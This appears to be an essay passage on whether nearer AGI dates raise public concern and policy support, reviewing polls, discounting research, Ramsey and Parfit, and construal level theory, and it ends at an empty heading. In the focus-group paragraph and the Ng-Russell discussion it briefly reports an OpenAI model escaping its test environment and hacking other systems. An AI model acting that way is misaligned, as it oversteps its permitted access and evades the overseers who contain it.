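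Many people supported AI policy without worrying much. About 51% favoured a pause on some kinds of AI research, and 70% favoured a federal regulator like the one for food and drugs. Since 28% worried a fair amount or more, at least 23% of adults must have backed the pause while worrying little or not at all. In Menon and Zhang's experiment, worry rose but policy support did not change. Advocates may therefore be wrong to assume that frightening people is either necessary or sufficient to win their support.

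In June 2023 Rethink Priorities asked another 2,407 adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. The average answer was 26%, the median was 15% and the most common answer was around 1%. An estimated 13% of adults would have said zero. Daily worry had barely changed since April, and 68% still worried a little or not at all.

In 2026, voters were still far more likely to believe that AI might end humanity than to rank it as a top issue. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June. Of these, 27% said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters polled thought extinction was likely but did not rank AI in their top two. "Don't care" is too harsh a description of these voters, because someone who can't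 pay her rent may put the cost of living and health care first and still care about extinction, especially if she thinks it's many decades away.

### People who said "not yet"

Some people give the date as their reason for not caring more. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. In the June poll, 59% of Americans agreed with it and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities then recruited 1,101 new participants and asked them to explain their answers. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* classifies the comments of the 342 who disagreed, some of whom gave more than one reason.

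| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36.0% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will stay in control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of causing harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

One person who said "not yet" explained that they had written a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, "and here we are 39 years later". Another said they couldn't get Siri to take dictation reliably. A third didn't expect AI to threaten humanity within the next century. Many of them seemed to think it obvious that if AI can't cause extinction today, nobody needs to worry about it today. That follows only if there will be enough time to respond once the danger is clear, an assumption hardly anyone stated.

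A convincing near date should persuade these people most, but there weren't many of them. The 21.6% amounts to about 74 people, or just under 7% of everyone Rethink Priorities recruited. Persuading all 74 and nobody else would have raised agreement by less than seven percentage points, only slightly more than the differences to expect by chance in an experiment the size of Menon and Zhang's. Of the 74, 27 had also said that other priorities mattered more, so a new date might not have been enough to persuade them.

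This estimate may be too low, because some people who put other priorities first were also thinking about timing. One called climate change "a closer problem". It may also be too high, because the reasons people give for an opinion often aren't what produced it, and someone who can no longer say AGI is far away can find another reason not to worry. The sample was small and didn't represent the population.

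Rethink Priorities suggests that campaigners could respond to people who say "not yet" by explaining why preparations have to begin long before the danger arrives, without arguing that AGI is near. This would at least avoid a dispute about when AGI will arrive.

### The kind of harm and the date of harm

What harm AI might do and when it might do it are separate questions, but discussions of AI often combine them by contrasting "immediate" harms, such as job losses and biased algorithms, with "existential" ones, such as extinction in the far future. AI could take most jobs in 2060, and *AI 2027* describes extinction as possible much sooner than that. If people react more strongly to a story about jobs this year than to one about extinction someday, either the harm or the date could be the reason.

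The largest experiments on this question vary the harm people read about. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the common complaint that talk of doomsday draws attention away from problems AI already causes. In three experiments between February and June 2024, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain saw either five news headlines with short introductions or no headlines. The headlines were about existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the answers.

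Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't reliably reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result was borderline after correction for the number of tests, and it disappeared in the third and largest experiment. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), notes that doomsday stories might distract governments and funders even if they don't distract individual readers.

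Whether or not they had seen headlines, people thought immediate harms were much more likely than existential ones, though they expected both to be about equally serious if they occurred. Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely each harm was within the next ten years, so the gap can't be explained by people judging the harms over different periods. But some may have rated extinction as unlikely because they thought ten years was too soon for it. A second question about the next fifty years would have shown how many people did so.

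In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked which messages would move people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on six themes with 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs scored highest and those about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six themes.

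Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that "diffuse or long-term threats" struggle to capture attention. But they didn't vary the date, so they can't tell whether messages about existential risk did badly because people think of it as far off. The rest of their ranking makes that explanation doubtful. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which are not an everyday concern, did moderately well. Messages about inequality, which people already live with, were more often among the least persuasive. How easily people can picture a harm, or how believable they find it, may matter more than when they expect it. The method also only ranks messages, so the one that comes last may still persuade many people.

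In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. This may help explain why Menon and Zhang's texts raised worry without raising support for basic income or retraining programmes. People who see job loss as their own problem to solve can become more worried about it without wanting the government to do more.

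Campaigners may be able to combine present and future risks in one message. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups from July and August 2026 in which conservatives and liberals reacted to messages about AI risk. The message that worked with both groups began with current problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, then moved to an emerging one, an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with future catastrophe. Engagious didn't randomly assign people to hear the parts in a different order or with different dates, so the sequence may have mattered less than the examples.

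An experiment that separates the effect of the harm from the effect of the date would need at least four texts: job losses by 2030, job losses by 2060, extinction by 2030 and extinction by 2060. It would also need about 12,500 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.1 SD difference between the date's effect for one harm and its effect for the other. That is more people than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their three experiments combined.

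## Why does a distant threat count for less, and is that a mistake?

People usually give a harm less weight the later it will arrive, which economists call discounting, and only some of their reasons are good. In surveys from the early 1990s, the typical American treated saving one life today as equal to saving six in 25 years. But Menon and Zhang's participants were not much more alarmed by job losses from AI in 2026 than by job losses in 2060. This may be partly because some causes of discounting hardly apply to AGI.

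### How quickly the weight falls

A discount rate is the yearly rate at which a future benefit or harm loses weight in a present decision. In exponential discounting, the rate stays constant. If a harm today has a weight of 1, the same harm D years from now has a weight of e^(−rD), where r is the discount rate and e is about 2.718. In hyperbolic discounting, the weight is 1/(1 + kD), where k is the initial yearly rate. The rate shrinks as the delay grows, so an extra year reduces the weight a lot when the harm is close but hardly at all when it is a century away.

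With r at 5% and k at 0.1, the formulas give the same harm these weights:

| Delay | Exponential weight | Hyperbolic weight |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 86% | 77% |
| 30 years | 22% | 25% |
| 100 years | 0.7% | 9% |

An exponential discounter and a hyperbolic discounter nearly agree about a harm 30 years away, but not about one in the next century. The exponential discounter would treat 1,000 deaths in 2126 like seven deaths today, and the hyperbolic discounter would treat them like 91.

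Economists adopted the exponential formula largely because it was simple. Paul Samuelson, who introduced it in 1937, called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people behave this way. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) reviews many studies in which they didn't. In 1981, for example, Richard Thaler asked people how much they would want later in place of $15 now. The typical answers were $20 in a month and $100 in ten years, which work out at yearly rates of 345% and 19%. A falling rate can make people reverse their choices. Someone may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take $100 today over $110 tomorrow.

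These findings are an unreliable guide to how people react to AGI. When Frederick and colleagues compared discount rates across studies and excluded those with horizons of a year or less, they found no evidence that the rate kept falling. The best evidence for the hyperbolic curve therefore covers days and months, while AGI forecasts differ by years and decades. Many of the questions were also about modest gains, and people discount gains more than losses and small amounts more than large ones. Thaler's participants discounted $15 at 139% over a year but $3,000 at only 29%. In many studies, a substantial share of people preferred to take a loss immediately rather than later. A catastrophe is a very large loss, so people may discount it much less than they discount a small windfall.

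### Six lives in 25 years, 44 in a century

Questions about saving lives are more relevant here. For *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (1994), Cropper, Aydede and Portney surveyed Americans by telephone in 1990 and 1991. They told people that the government could afford only one of two equally expensive programmes to control pollution. One would save 100 lives now and the other, in a typical version, would save 200 lives 25 years from now. Other people heard about delays of five, ten, 50 or 100 years. After each person chose, the interviewer changed the terms and asked again. From the answers, the researchers estimated the trade between lives now and lives later that the median person would just accept.

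| Delay | Future lives equal to one life today | Yearly discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.3 | 16.8% |
| 10 years | 3 | 11.2% |
| 25 years | 6 | 7.4% |
| 50 years | 11 | 4.8% |
| 100 years | 44 | 3.8% |

The rates come from the exponential formula. If N future lives equal one life today, each has a weight of 1/N, and the yearly rate is the natural logarithm of N divided by the delay in years. For 100 years that is 3.78 ÷ 100, or 3.8%. For 25 years it is 1.79 ÷ 25, or 7.2%. This is slightly below the table's rate because the unrounded number of lives was closer to 6.4.

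Cropper and colleagues give 45 lives in their abstract and 44 in their text, which barely affects the rate. But their introduction puts the rate over a century at 3.4%, which would make one life today equal to only 30 lives a century from now. Their results give 3.4% as the average rate, calculated by assuming that individual rates follow a bell curve, so they probably quoted the average in the introduction by mistake instead of the median.

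Neither discounting formula fits these answers, but the hyperbolic one comes far closer. Someone who wanted six lives after 25 years would want 1,296 (6 × 6 × 6 × 6) after a hundred if they discounted exponentially, or 21 if they discounted hyperbolically, with a k of 0.2. The actual answer was 44. The comparison is reasonably safe because both answers came from the same Maryland survey, in which half the households were asked about 25 years and half about 100. The figures for other delays came from a national survey and one around Washington, so some of the differences between rows could reflect who answered.

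People also disagreed deeply, which the median doesn't show. When the choice was between saving 100 lives today and 4,000 lives in 25 years, 38% chose to save the 100. When the alternative was 7,000 lives in a century, 47% still did. These people may have had no rate at which they would trade present lives for future ones. They seem to have rejected the idea that the government should put the future first. About 10% chose the later programme even when it saved fewer lives. If the public is this divided about AGI too, a date in 2126 would mean almost nothing to nearly half of readers and a good deal to some of the others.

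### Impatience, doubt and faith in later generations

People can care less about a later harm without being impatient. Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" for giving a later outcome less weight for any reason, and "time preference" for impatience, the preference for having good things sooner simply because they are sooner. A person who expects the harm never to happen, or expects somebody to have fixed it by then, is discounting it for a reason other than impatience.

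In Cropper and colleagues' Washington survey, which used delays of 25 to 100 years, interviewers asked everyone who had always chosen to save lives today to explain why. Although these respondents favoured the present most, only about 32% gave the reason closest to pure impatience, that one should live day by day. Almost as many, 31%, thought better technology would save people in the future, and 15% said the future was uncertain. Only 6.5% mentioned that the life saved might be their own or a relative's.

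Doubt about whether a later programme will work can't easily explain the size of the discount on its own. Suppose someone cares equally about a life today and a life in 25 years, and is certain that a programme today would succeed. To want six future lives for each present one, she would have to think the later programme had an 83% chance of failing. To want 44 lives after a century, she would have to put the chance of failure at about 98%. Governments do abandon programmes, but that is a lot of doubt, so the median person probably had other reasons as well.

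Trusting later generations to deal with a threat is harder to justify for AGI than for pollution. Better filters and cancer treatments could easily make a pollutant less deadly before it would have killed anyone. With AGI, the technology that improves in the meantime is also the source of the danger. People in 2060 will presumably know more about controlling AI, but they may also have much more powerful AI to control.

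If doubt and hopes for technology produce much of the discount, people should discount less when the question doesn't bring these things to mind. Shane Frederick, the lead author of the 2002 review, tested several ways of asking in a 2003 study of 401 people. The results varied widely, and many versions showed no preference for the present generation. *Do People Favour Policies that Protect Future Generations?* (Graham, Bland and colleagues, 2017) describes one of his questions, which offered a choice between saving 300 lives in the respondent's own generation and saving 100 in that generation, 100 in their children's and 100 in their grandchildren's. Eighty percent chose the equal split.

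Graham and colleagues then put a similar question to a representative sample of British adults in 2013. Respondents chose between three health policies that would each save six million lives. One saved three million in the respondent's generation, two million in the next and one million in the one after. Another saved nobody in the respondent's generation and three million in each of the next two. The third saved two million in each of the three generations. Because the totals were the same, anyone even slightly impatient should have picked the policy that most favoured their own generation, but only 13% did, while 54% picked equal shares.

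Graham and colleagues suspected that people were choosing equality because it sounded fair, so they replaced the equal policy with one that saved one million lives in the respondent's generation, two million in the next and three million in the one after. The share who favoured their own generation rose to 23%, but 51% chose the new policy, even though it favoured their grandchildren's generation. When the question was about preventing disastrous floods, which made the benefits less personal, about 30% favoured their own generation.

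These answers don't refute Cropper and colleagues' results. Nobody in the British survey had to accept fewer lives saved overall to help a particular generation, so the survey can't show how many future lives people would trade for a present one. "Your grandchildren's generation" also sounds like family, while people who will be alive in 25 or 100 years sound like strangers. In both versions, the most popular policy was a compromise between two more lopsided ones, which many people find attractive for its own sake. But if rewording a question can remove most of the discount, the six-to-one ratio partly reflects what Americans were thinking about when they answered, and isn't a fixed measure of how much they care about the future.

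### Should warnings stick to the near term?

In *Humanity isn't remotely longtermist*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, Herd (2024) argues that warnings about AGI should concern the near term because people discount the distant future. Longtermists hold that improving the far future should be one of our main moral priorities, but Herd thinks most people "barely care about possibilities even twenty years out". In his experience, sceptics often begin by saying that AGI wouldn't kill anyone, then later reveal that they feel this way mainly because they don't expect real AGI in their lifetimes. He thinks arguing about the danger is pointless until they accept that AGI might come soon. He recommends telling them politely that many people with relevant expertise expect it soon and many others don't, so it would be unwise to rule out an early date.

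Herd probably overstates the point, which he bases on what he has seen in conversation, politics and the economy. Interpolating between Cropper and colleagues' results for ten and 25 years suggests that the median person counted a life 20 years away as about a fifth of a life today. That discount is steep, but a catastrophe would still matter a great deal at a fifth of its weight. Even a century away, at 44 to one, eight billion deaths would count as much as about 180 million deaths today. Scaling up a survey question this way is crude, but the result suggests that delay alone can't explain why so few of the American voters who expect AI to drive humanity extinct rank it as a top issue. Herd's description fits the 38% who wouldn't trade 100 lives today for 4,000 in 25 years much better than it fits the median person.

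Several readers objected. One, Noosphere89, disputed Herd's aside that utilitarianism, roughly the view that people should maximise total wellbeing, implies longtermism. Noosphere89 argued that a utilitarian can choose a discount rate, and that at 2% to 5% a year the far future counts for little. Herd replied that anyone who discounts people for being born later isn't treating everyone equally. The dispute matters little for AGI in twenty years, because a harm that far away keeps 67% of its weight at 2% and 37% at 5%, so neither rate would justify ignoring it.

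Another reader, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, wanted to separate caring less about the future from being unsure what will happen. He thinks economists often observe the uncertainty, or a mixture of the two, and call it impatience. Herd agreed, but the distinction complicates his advice. A nearer date should help persuade someone who is impatient, but someone who is unsure needs better evidence and may find a near date even harder to believe.

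The most damaging objection came from a reader called Seed, who argued that people ignore what might happen in twenty years because they can't see how their present choices affect it. Seed thought they would care more if they knew their options and where each would lead, even if the date stayed the same. Herd mostly accepted this but found it hard to apply, since serious thinkers disagree about whether to slow AI down or to speed up defensive technology. That is a real difficulty for campaigners, but moving the date of AGI from 2050 to 2030 wouldn't make it any easier for people to see what to do.

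Menon and Zhang's experiment is also some evidence against Herd's view, because near dates should have caused more worry if distance were the main obstacle. But their texts hardly changed participants' estimates of when automation would arrive. Herd recommends changing those estimates, so nobody has yet tested that advice properly.

### Is impatience itself a mistake?

The philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey thought it was, at least when a whole society makes the decision. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, asked how much of its income a nation should save for later generations. He declined to count later enjoyments for less than earlier ones, a practice he called "ethically indefensible" and blamed on weak imagination. A few years earlier the economist Arthur Pigou had similarly written that our "telescopic faculty is defective", so that future pleasures look smaller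 than they are. On this view, discounting a death in 2100 just because it happens in 2100 is like thinking that a ship on the horizon is tiny. (Whether people really do picture distant events more vaguely is a question for psychologists.)

Ramsey did include discounting in a later part of the paper, at a rate of about 0.7% a year, which halves the weight of enjoyment over a century. Cropper and colleagues' median respondent gave a life a century from now one forty-fourth the weight of a life today.

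He also insisted that the rate stay constant, and his reason amounts to a separate argument against hyperbolic discounting. If the rate is higher for the first fifty years than afterwards, people today and people fifty years from now will disagree about the same events, even if they share the same outlook. The same problem could arise in preparing for AGI if people had to pay in 25 years for a precaution that prevents a harm in 30. With a k of 0.1, people today would approve of the precaution if the harm were at least 1.14 times as large as the cost. But when payment was due, and the harm was still five years away, they would want the harm to be at least 1.5 times as large. If it were 1.3 times as large, they would plan to take the precaution and then refuse when the time came. An exponential discounter at 5% would require 1.28 times on both occasions, so she would carry out her plan, though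 she might be wrong to discount at all.

The main difficulty with Ramsey's position is how much sacrifice it would require. In his own illustration, a family with an income of £500 a year should save about £300 of it, which he admitted was far more than anyone would normally suggest. If the future counts in full and there is a great deal of it, present people could owe it nearly everything they have. This is a good reason to limit how much one generation must sacrifice, but it doesn't justify refusing a small sacrifice to guard against a disaster. We can also set such a limit without treating later deaths as less important.

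Ramsey didn't always talk this way. Dasgupta (2023), in *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*, quotes a talk that Ramsey gave to a private Cambridge society in 1925. Ramsey said that the world would eventually cool and everything would die, but that this was a long way off and "its present value at compound interest is almost nothing". He may have changed his mind by 1928, or he may have been more guarded in print. Dasgupta prefers the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation, that Ramsey was describing his own feelings in the talk and the right policy for a society in the paper. A person can feel nothing about an extinction in the distant future and still think that governments should count it.

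It also matters whose future is at stake. Frederick (2006), in *Valuing future life and future lives*, separates discounting one's own later wellbeing from discounting the wellbeing of other people who will be alive then. Frederick and colleagues found the most compelling defence of impatience about one's own future in the work of the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit argued that people change as they age, so fewer of a woman's present hopes, plans and loves will survive in her at 80 than at 45. If those connections are what make a future self hers, it can't be irrational for her to care somewhat less about the more distant one. The evidence doesn't support this as an explanation of why people discount. Frederick tested whether people who felt that they changed more over five years also discounted money more, and found no relationship. A survey can't refute Parfit's argument, though, because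 it is about whether such discounting is reasonable.

Parfit's argument doesn't extend to other people. It depends on the connections between a person's present and future selves weakening over time, and a child born in 2090 has no present self. Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that distance in time, like distance in space, doesn't make a harm to someone else matter less. So a forty-year-old who expects AGI in 2060 may reasonably care a little less about what it does to her at 74, but she can't use the same reason to care less about what it does to everyone else.

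### Aliens in the inbox and crowds on Mars

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, as TIME recounts, the computer scientist Stuart Russell gives an example that makes indifference to a distant threat look absurd. A superior alien civilisation emails humanity, "Be warned: we shall arrive in 30–50 years," and receives an automatic reply saying that humanity is out of the office and will respond when it gets back.

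Russell's example shows that a delay of several decades doesn't excuse doing nothing. Most readers will feel that thirty years is not long to prepare for such visitors, even if they discount future harms. At 5% a year, a harm 40 years away keeps about 14% of its weight, which is still a great deal when the fate of humanity is at stake. But the humans in the example have a message from the aliens themselves, while people in 2019 had only forecasts of AGI, and the forecasters disagreed. Someone could therefore agree that humanity should respond to the aliens' message and still doubt that AGI was coming.

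Russell himself expected a longer wait than the aliens announce. In *Russell's Human Compatible* (2020), a review of the book, the economist Robin Hanson quotes him giving a timeline of about eighty years, which Russell considered much more conservative than the typical AI researcher's. Hanson reads him as saying that there is plenty of time and that only a few people need to look into the problem. Russell's case for starting early therefore didn't rely on a near date.

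Andrew Ng, a leading machine-learning researcher, gave the best-known argument for waiting. In 2015, when he was chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, he said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. Overcrowding there could be a serious problem one day, but nobody has set foot on the planet yet. Anyone who tried to solve it now would have to guess how settlers would live, would probably guess wrong, and would have less time for problems that people already have.

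This argument is better than one from impatience because it doesn't require anyone to value future people less. Early work on a poorly understood technology is often wasted. A detailed 2015 plan for controlling that year's AI systems would be of little use now, because companies build AI so differently. Dario Amodei, who takes the danger seriously, has a similar and more recent view that 2023 was too early to slow AI down.

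Ng's comparison is weaker than his reasoning. Russell replied in *Human Compatible* that AI researchers are more like people planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what anyone will breathe there. The settlers would need air on the day they arrived, whereas the overcrowding in Ng's comparison would take generations and everyone would see it coming. AI has developed more as Russell's comparison suggests. The OpenAI model that Engagious described to its focus groups escaped only about eleven years after Ng's remark.

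### When nobody knows the date

The examples so far have mostly used a known date, but forecasters give a wide spread of dates for AGI, and this changes what a consistent discounter should do. She should work out the weight for each possible date and then average the weights, rather than discount the average date. If she thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in 3, 30 or 100 years, then at a discount rate of 5% the weights are 86%, 22% and 0.7%, which average 36%. Nearly four-fifths of that comes from the three-year possibility. Discounting the average date, 44 years away, would give a weight of only 11%. The hyperbolic formula produces a smaller gap in the same direction, with 37% instead of 18%.

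The more steeply someone discounts the future, the more her decision should depend on the chance that AGI comes early. She is therefore making a mistake if she says that AGI hardly counts because it is probably decades away, even if she is entitled to her impatience. On Ramsey's position, which doesn't discount at all, a harm has the same weight whenever it comes. Someone who holds it would choose between preparing for an early arrival and a late one by asking where her effort would do more good.

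Doubt is a legitimate reason to give AGI less weight, but it should be counted only once. If the same woman thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI will never arrive, she should halve the 36% to 18%. She shouldn't reduce it again because experts disagree about the year, since she has already allowed for that by spreading her forecast over three dates. Faith in later generations is partly justified, because if AGI takes a century, people may well have become better at controlling it. In the three-year case, there are no later generations to rely on.

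The argument that early work may be wasted depends on how long the work takes. Suppose a useful preparation, such as training a generation of specialists, takes ten years and has no benefit until it is complete. Starting in 2026 instead of 2036 then makes a difference only if AGI arrives between 2036 and 2046. If it arrives earlier, both efforts are too late, and if it arrives later, both are ready in time. Someone who is sure AGI will arrive in 2100 can therefore wait, as Ng recommended. Someone who is sure it will arrive in 2030 can also wait, because this preparation can't be finished in time to help. But for someone who sees a 25% chance of AGI arriving between 2036 and 2046, a ten-year delay carries a 25% chance of losing everything the preparation would have achieved.

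She also has a three in four chance of gaining nothing by starting now, so Ng is right that early work will probably turn out to have been unnecessary, as most fire insurance does. Starting now is still worthwhile if it costs less than a quarter of the benefit, and if Russell needed only a few researchers, the cost was small. Money spent too early is lost, however, on work that requires a close look at the finished technology, because nobody can do that work properly in advance, whatever the date.

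Waiting for a clear sign that AGI is close would work if the sign came early enough to leave time to prepare. Russell, despite his estimate of eighty years, warned that superintelligence "could arrive quite suddenly" if it turned out to need only one more conceptual breakthrough. If preparation takes ten years and the sign comes two years ahead, people who wait for it will start eight years too late.

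## Does making a threat feel closer change what people support?

Making a threat feel closer sometimes changes what people support, but researchers have found it much easier to change how close a threat feels than what people want done about it. In two experiments by Ashkinaze and colleagues, people spent several minutes writing about how one of two risks might disrupt their own lives. Compared with reading an expert's text, writing made each risk feel closer by almost the same amount, but it raised policy support more than three times as much for one risk as for the other.

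How close an event feels depends on more than its date. Someone may accept that AGI will arrive in 2030 and still feel that it will happen to other people, somewhere else. Psychologists use the term "psychological distance" for how far away an event feels. Some study how this distance changes the way people picture the event, and others study how it changes their fear of it.

### Keys in locks and secure houses

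*Climate Change From a Distance* explains that an event can feel distant because of when it happens, where, to whom, or how likely it is. To a translator, job losses from AI would feel very close if she were almost certain to lose her own job next month, and remote if they were unlikely and would affect factory workers abroad in 2100. In *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010), the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman argue that these four kinds of distance are related in people's minds. If so, a later date for AGI could also make it seem less likely and more like a problem for strangers.

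According to construal level theory, people picture distant events abstractly and close events concretely. They may think of next summer's holiday as a rest, but the night before they leave, they think about passports, packing and the taxi. Trope and Liberman (2003), in *Temporal Construal*, suggest that people develop this habit because details usually become available late, and because people can often put off thinking about them. The habit then persists even when they know just as much about the distant event as about the close one.

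In their best-known test, participants imagined doing 19 everyday activities either tomorrow or next year, and chose between two descriptions of each. "Locking a door", for example, could be "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house". People who imagined next year more often chose descriptions that gave the activity's purpose instead of its method.

The theory's main prediction about decisions is that people judge distant plans mainly by how attractive the result would be, and close plans by how hard it would be to achieve. This is because, according to the theory, people think about an action's purpose when an event is distant, which determines whether the action is desirable, and about its method when the event is close, which determines whether it is feasible.

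Students at Tel Aviv University behaved this way when they chose their coursework. Some assignments had an interesting topic, such as romantic love, but required reading in English, a foreign language for them. Others were in Hebrew but had a less interesting topic, the history of social psychology. Students tended to choose the Hebrew assignments when the work would start immediately and the English ones when it would start nine weeks later, although they would have a week to complete it in either case. Another group planned how many hours they would spend on activities such as studying, paid work and television. They allocated 67.5 hours for the next week and 81.5 hours for a week a year away.

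Trope and Liberman found a similar pattern with gambles. People bid the most for a good chance of a small prize when the gamble was the same day, but for a small chance of a large prize when it was two months away.

The theory suggests that people who hear that AGI will arrive in 2100 will think mainly about whether the result would be wonderful or terrible, while people who hear 2030 will think more about how likely it is and what a response would involve. Someone might like the idea of a basic income in 2060 as a fair way to share the wealth that AI creates, but think of one starting in 2030 as a tax rise and a new government department. Under this theory, a nearer date could therefore reduce support for a policy that sounds better in outline than in detail.

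People might even dread a distant event more than a near one. Trope and Liberman describe an experiment in which people listed what they expected to happen on a bad day, either tomorrow or a year from now, and rated how unpleasant each event would be. They expected the distant bad day to be worse, and their ratings of its events varied less.

### Idealism at a distance and fear up close

The economist Robin Hanson turned the theory into a distinction between "near" and "far" thinking, which he summarised in *Near-Far Summary* on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He believes that anything near brings other near things to mind, and likewise for far things. According to LessWrong's *Near/far thinking*, near things include the present, one's own group, likely local events and safe, feasible acts. Far things include other people, hypothetical global events, risk-taking and confident predictions.

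AGI, as people usually describe it, has many of the features on the far list. It is global, hypothetical and the subject of many confident predictions. Changing the date from 2060 to 2030 makes AGI closer in time but doesn't change these other features, so on Hanson's account a near date might not be enough to make people think about AGI in a near way.

Hanson also thinks people are more idealistic about far things, and "more deluded and hypocritical". A voter might sincerely favour an ambitious plan for AGI arriving in 2100 because it requires nothing of her yet, then lose interest when it does. This is plausible, and it would be a reason to distrust polls about policies for the distant future. But Hanson was interpreting other people's experiments, so his claim is only as reliable as those experiments.

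In *Risk as Feelings* (2001), Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues argued that people's emotional reaction to a risk often differs from their considered view of it. Most theories of risky choice had assumed that people decide by combining how likely each outcome is with how bad it would be. Fear depends heavily on how vivid the danger is and how soon it will come, and much less on its probability. Someone who hates flying may be calm when she books her ticket and terrified at the gate, even though a crash has become no more likely.

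On this account, a near date should frighten people more than a distant one, even if they think AGI equally likely in both cases. This seems to conflict with the gambling results, in which people paid more attention to the odds when the gamble was close. Both could be true if closeness increases fear only when there is something to be afraid of, since losing a few dollars isn't frightening. Trope and Liberman similarly acknowledge that funniness, which they used as an example of emotional appeal in a study of how people choose films, is much milder than hunger or pain.

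Reading a sentence that names 2030 is probably more like the small gamble than the departure gate. The sentence gives readers a number but nothing to see or hear, and nothing has changed for them when they finish the survey a few minutes later. Loewenstein and colleagues' theory could therefore be right about fear and still predict little effect from a text like Menon and Zhang's.

Elke Weber, who co-wrote *Risk as Feelings*, later applied its idea to global warming. Weber (2006) argued that worry drives people's decisions about risk, and that people who aren't alarmed by a hazard don't take precautions against it. In many parts of the world, few people had yet experienced serious effects of warming, so few were alarmed. Her argument may well hold for precautions that take time or money, such as buying flood insurance. It is less convincing for opinions about policy, since telling a pollster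 you support something takes much less motivation than buying insurance. Many of the Americans in Rethink Priorities' poll supported a pause on some AI research without worrying much about AI.

### What 78 laboratories found

Much of the evidence for construal level theory comes from small experiments. The original door-locking study had 32 participants, and the typical study of its kind had about 70. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) repeated the door-locking study with 2,941 participants. This was part of a project in which 78 laboratories registered their methods in advance and tested all four kinds of distance on 11,775 people from 27 countries and regions.

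People who imagined doing the 19 activities tomorrow chose the abstract description 9.09 times on average, and people who imagined doing them next year chose it 9.41 times. The laboratories found an effect of 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original study. An effect as large as the original would have been a difference of nearly four activities.

Physical distance and low likelihood had no detectable effect. Social distance at first appeared to make people think less abstractly, the opposite of what the theory predicts. But the abstract descriptions tend to sound nicer, and participants chose nicer descriptions for a person who resembled them. The effect of social distance disappeared when Calderon and colleagues corrected for this. The same correction slightly raised the effect of time, to 0.12 standard deviations.

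When Calderon and colleagues asked people how close "tomorrow" or "next year" felt, next year felt further away by almost one standard deviation. The questionnaire also seems able to detect abstract thinking, since scores change by 1.42 standard deviations when researchers directly tell people to think abstractly or concretely. Yet feeling that an activity is further away hardly changes how abstractly people describe it.

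These results fit other recent work. A 2015 review of published experiments found a medium-sized effect of distance on abstraction. According to Calderon and colleagues, a 2024 reanalysis of the same data put the effect near zero after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. They also cite *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?*, an earlier large preregistered experiment by Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood, which found an effect in the predicted direction but much smaller than in the original studies.

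*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary by defenders of the theory, criticises the project for including many inattentive participants and people who weren't tested in their native language. It also objects to some of the translations and to weak or confusing ways of creating distance. The commentary reports an effect of time in both a reanalysis of some of the project's data and a new experiment.

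Some of these criticisms matter less than they might seem to. In the experiment on time, 21.5% of participants failed a question checking whether they had understood the instructions. Excluding them left the estimate at 0.08, though it was no longer clearly different from zero. Calderon and colleagues found no sign that the results varied by country or language, or that effects were larger in laboratories where the distance felt greater, but such comparisons wouldn't reveal a flaw that every laboratory shared. Finding an effect of time doesn't contradict the project, which also found one. The dispute is about whether the effect is large enough to matter. Another commentary, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, argues that researchers should use results like these to revise theories instead of declaring the theories a success or a failure.

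The project tested only the first step of the theory, that distance makes people think more abstractly. It didn't repeat the experiments in which students chose coursework or people bid on gambles, so those effects may be real. But if distance barely changes how abstractly people think, abstraction probably doesn't cause them. Calderon and colleagues also compared tomorrow with next year, a much smaller gap than between 2030 and 2100, and a larger gap might have a larger effect.

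A near date may also fail to make AGI more concrete because it adds no other details. Trope and Liberman think people associate closeness with detail because they usually learn more about an event as it approaches. A bride, for example, learns the names of the guests, the menu and the weather forecast. Someone who reads that AGI will arrive in 2030 instead of 2060 doesn't learn which company will build it, what will happen to her employer or what she will be doing that morning. If detail is what makes an event vivid, a survey that changes only the year leaves out what would make AGI vivid.

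### The year the climate leaves its past

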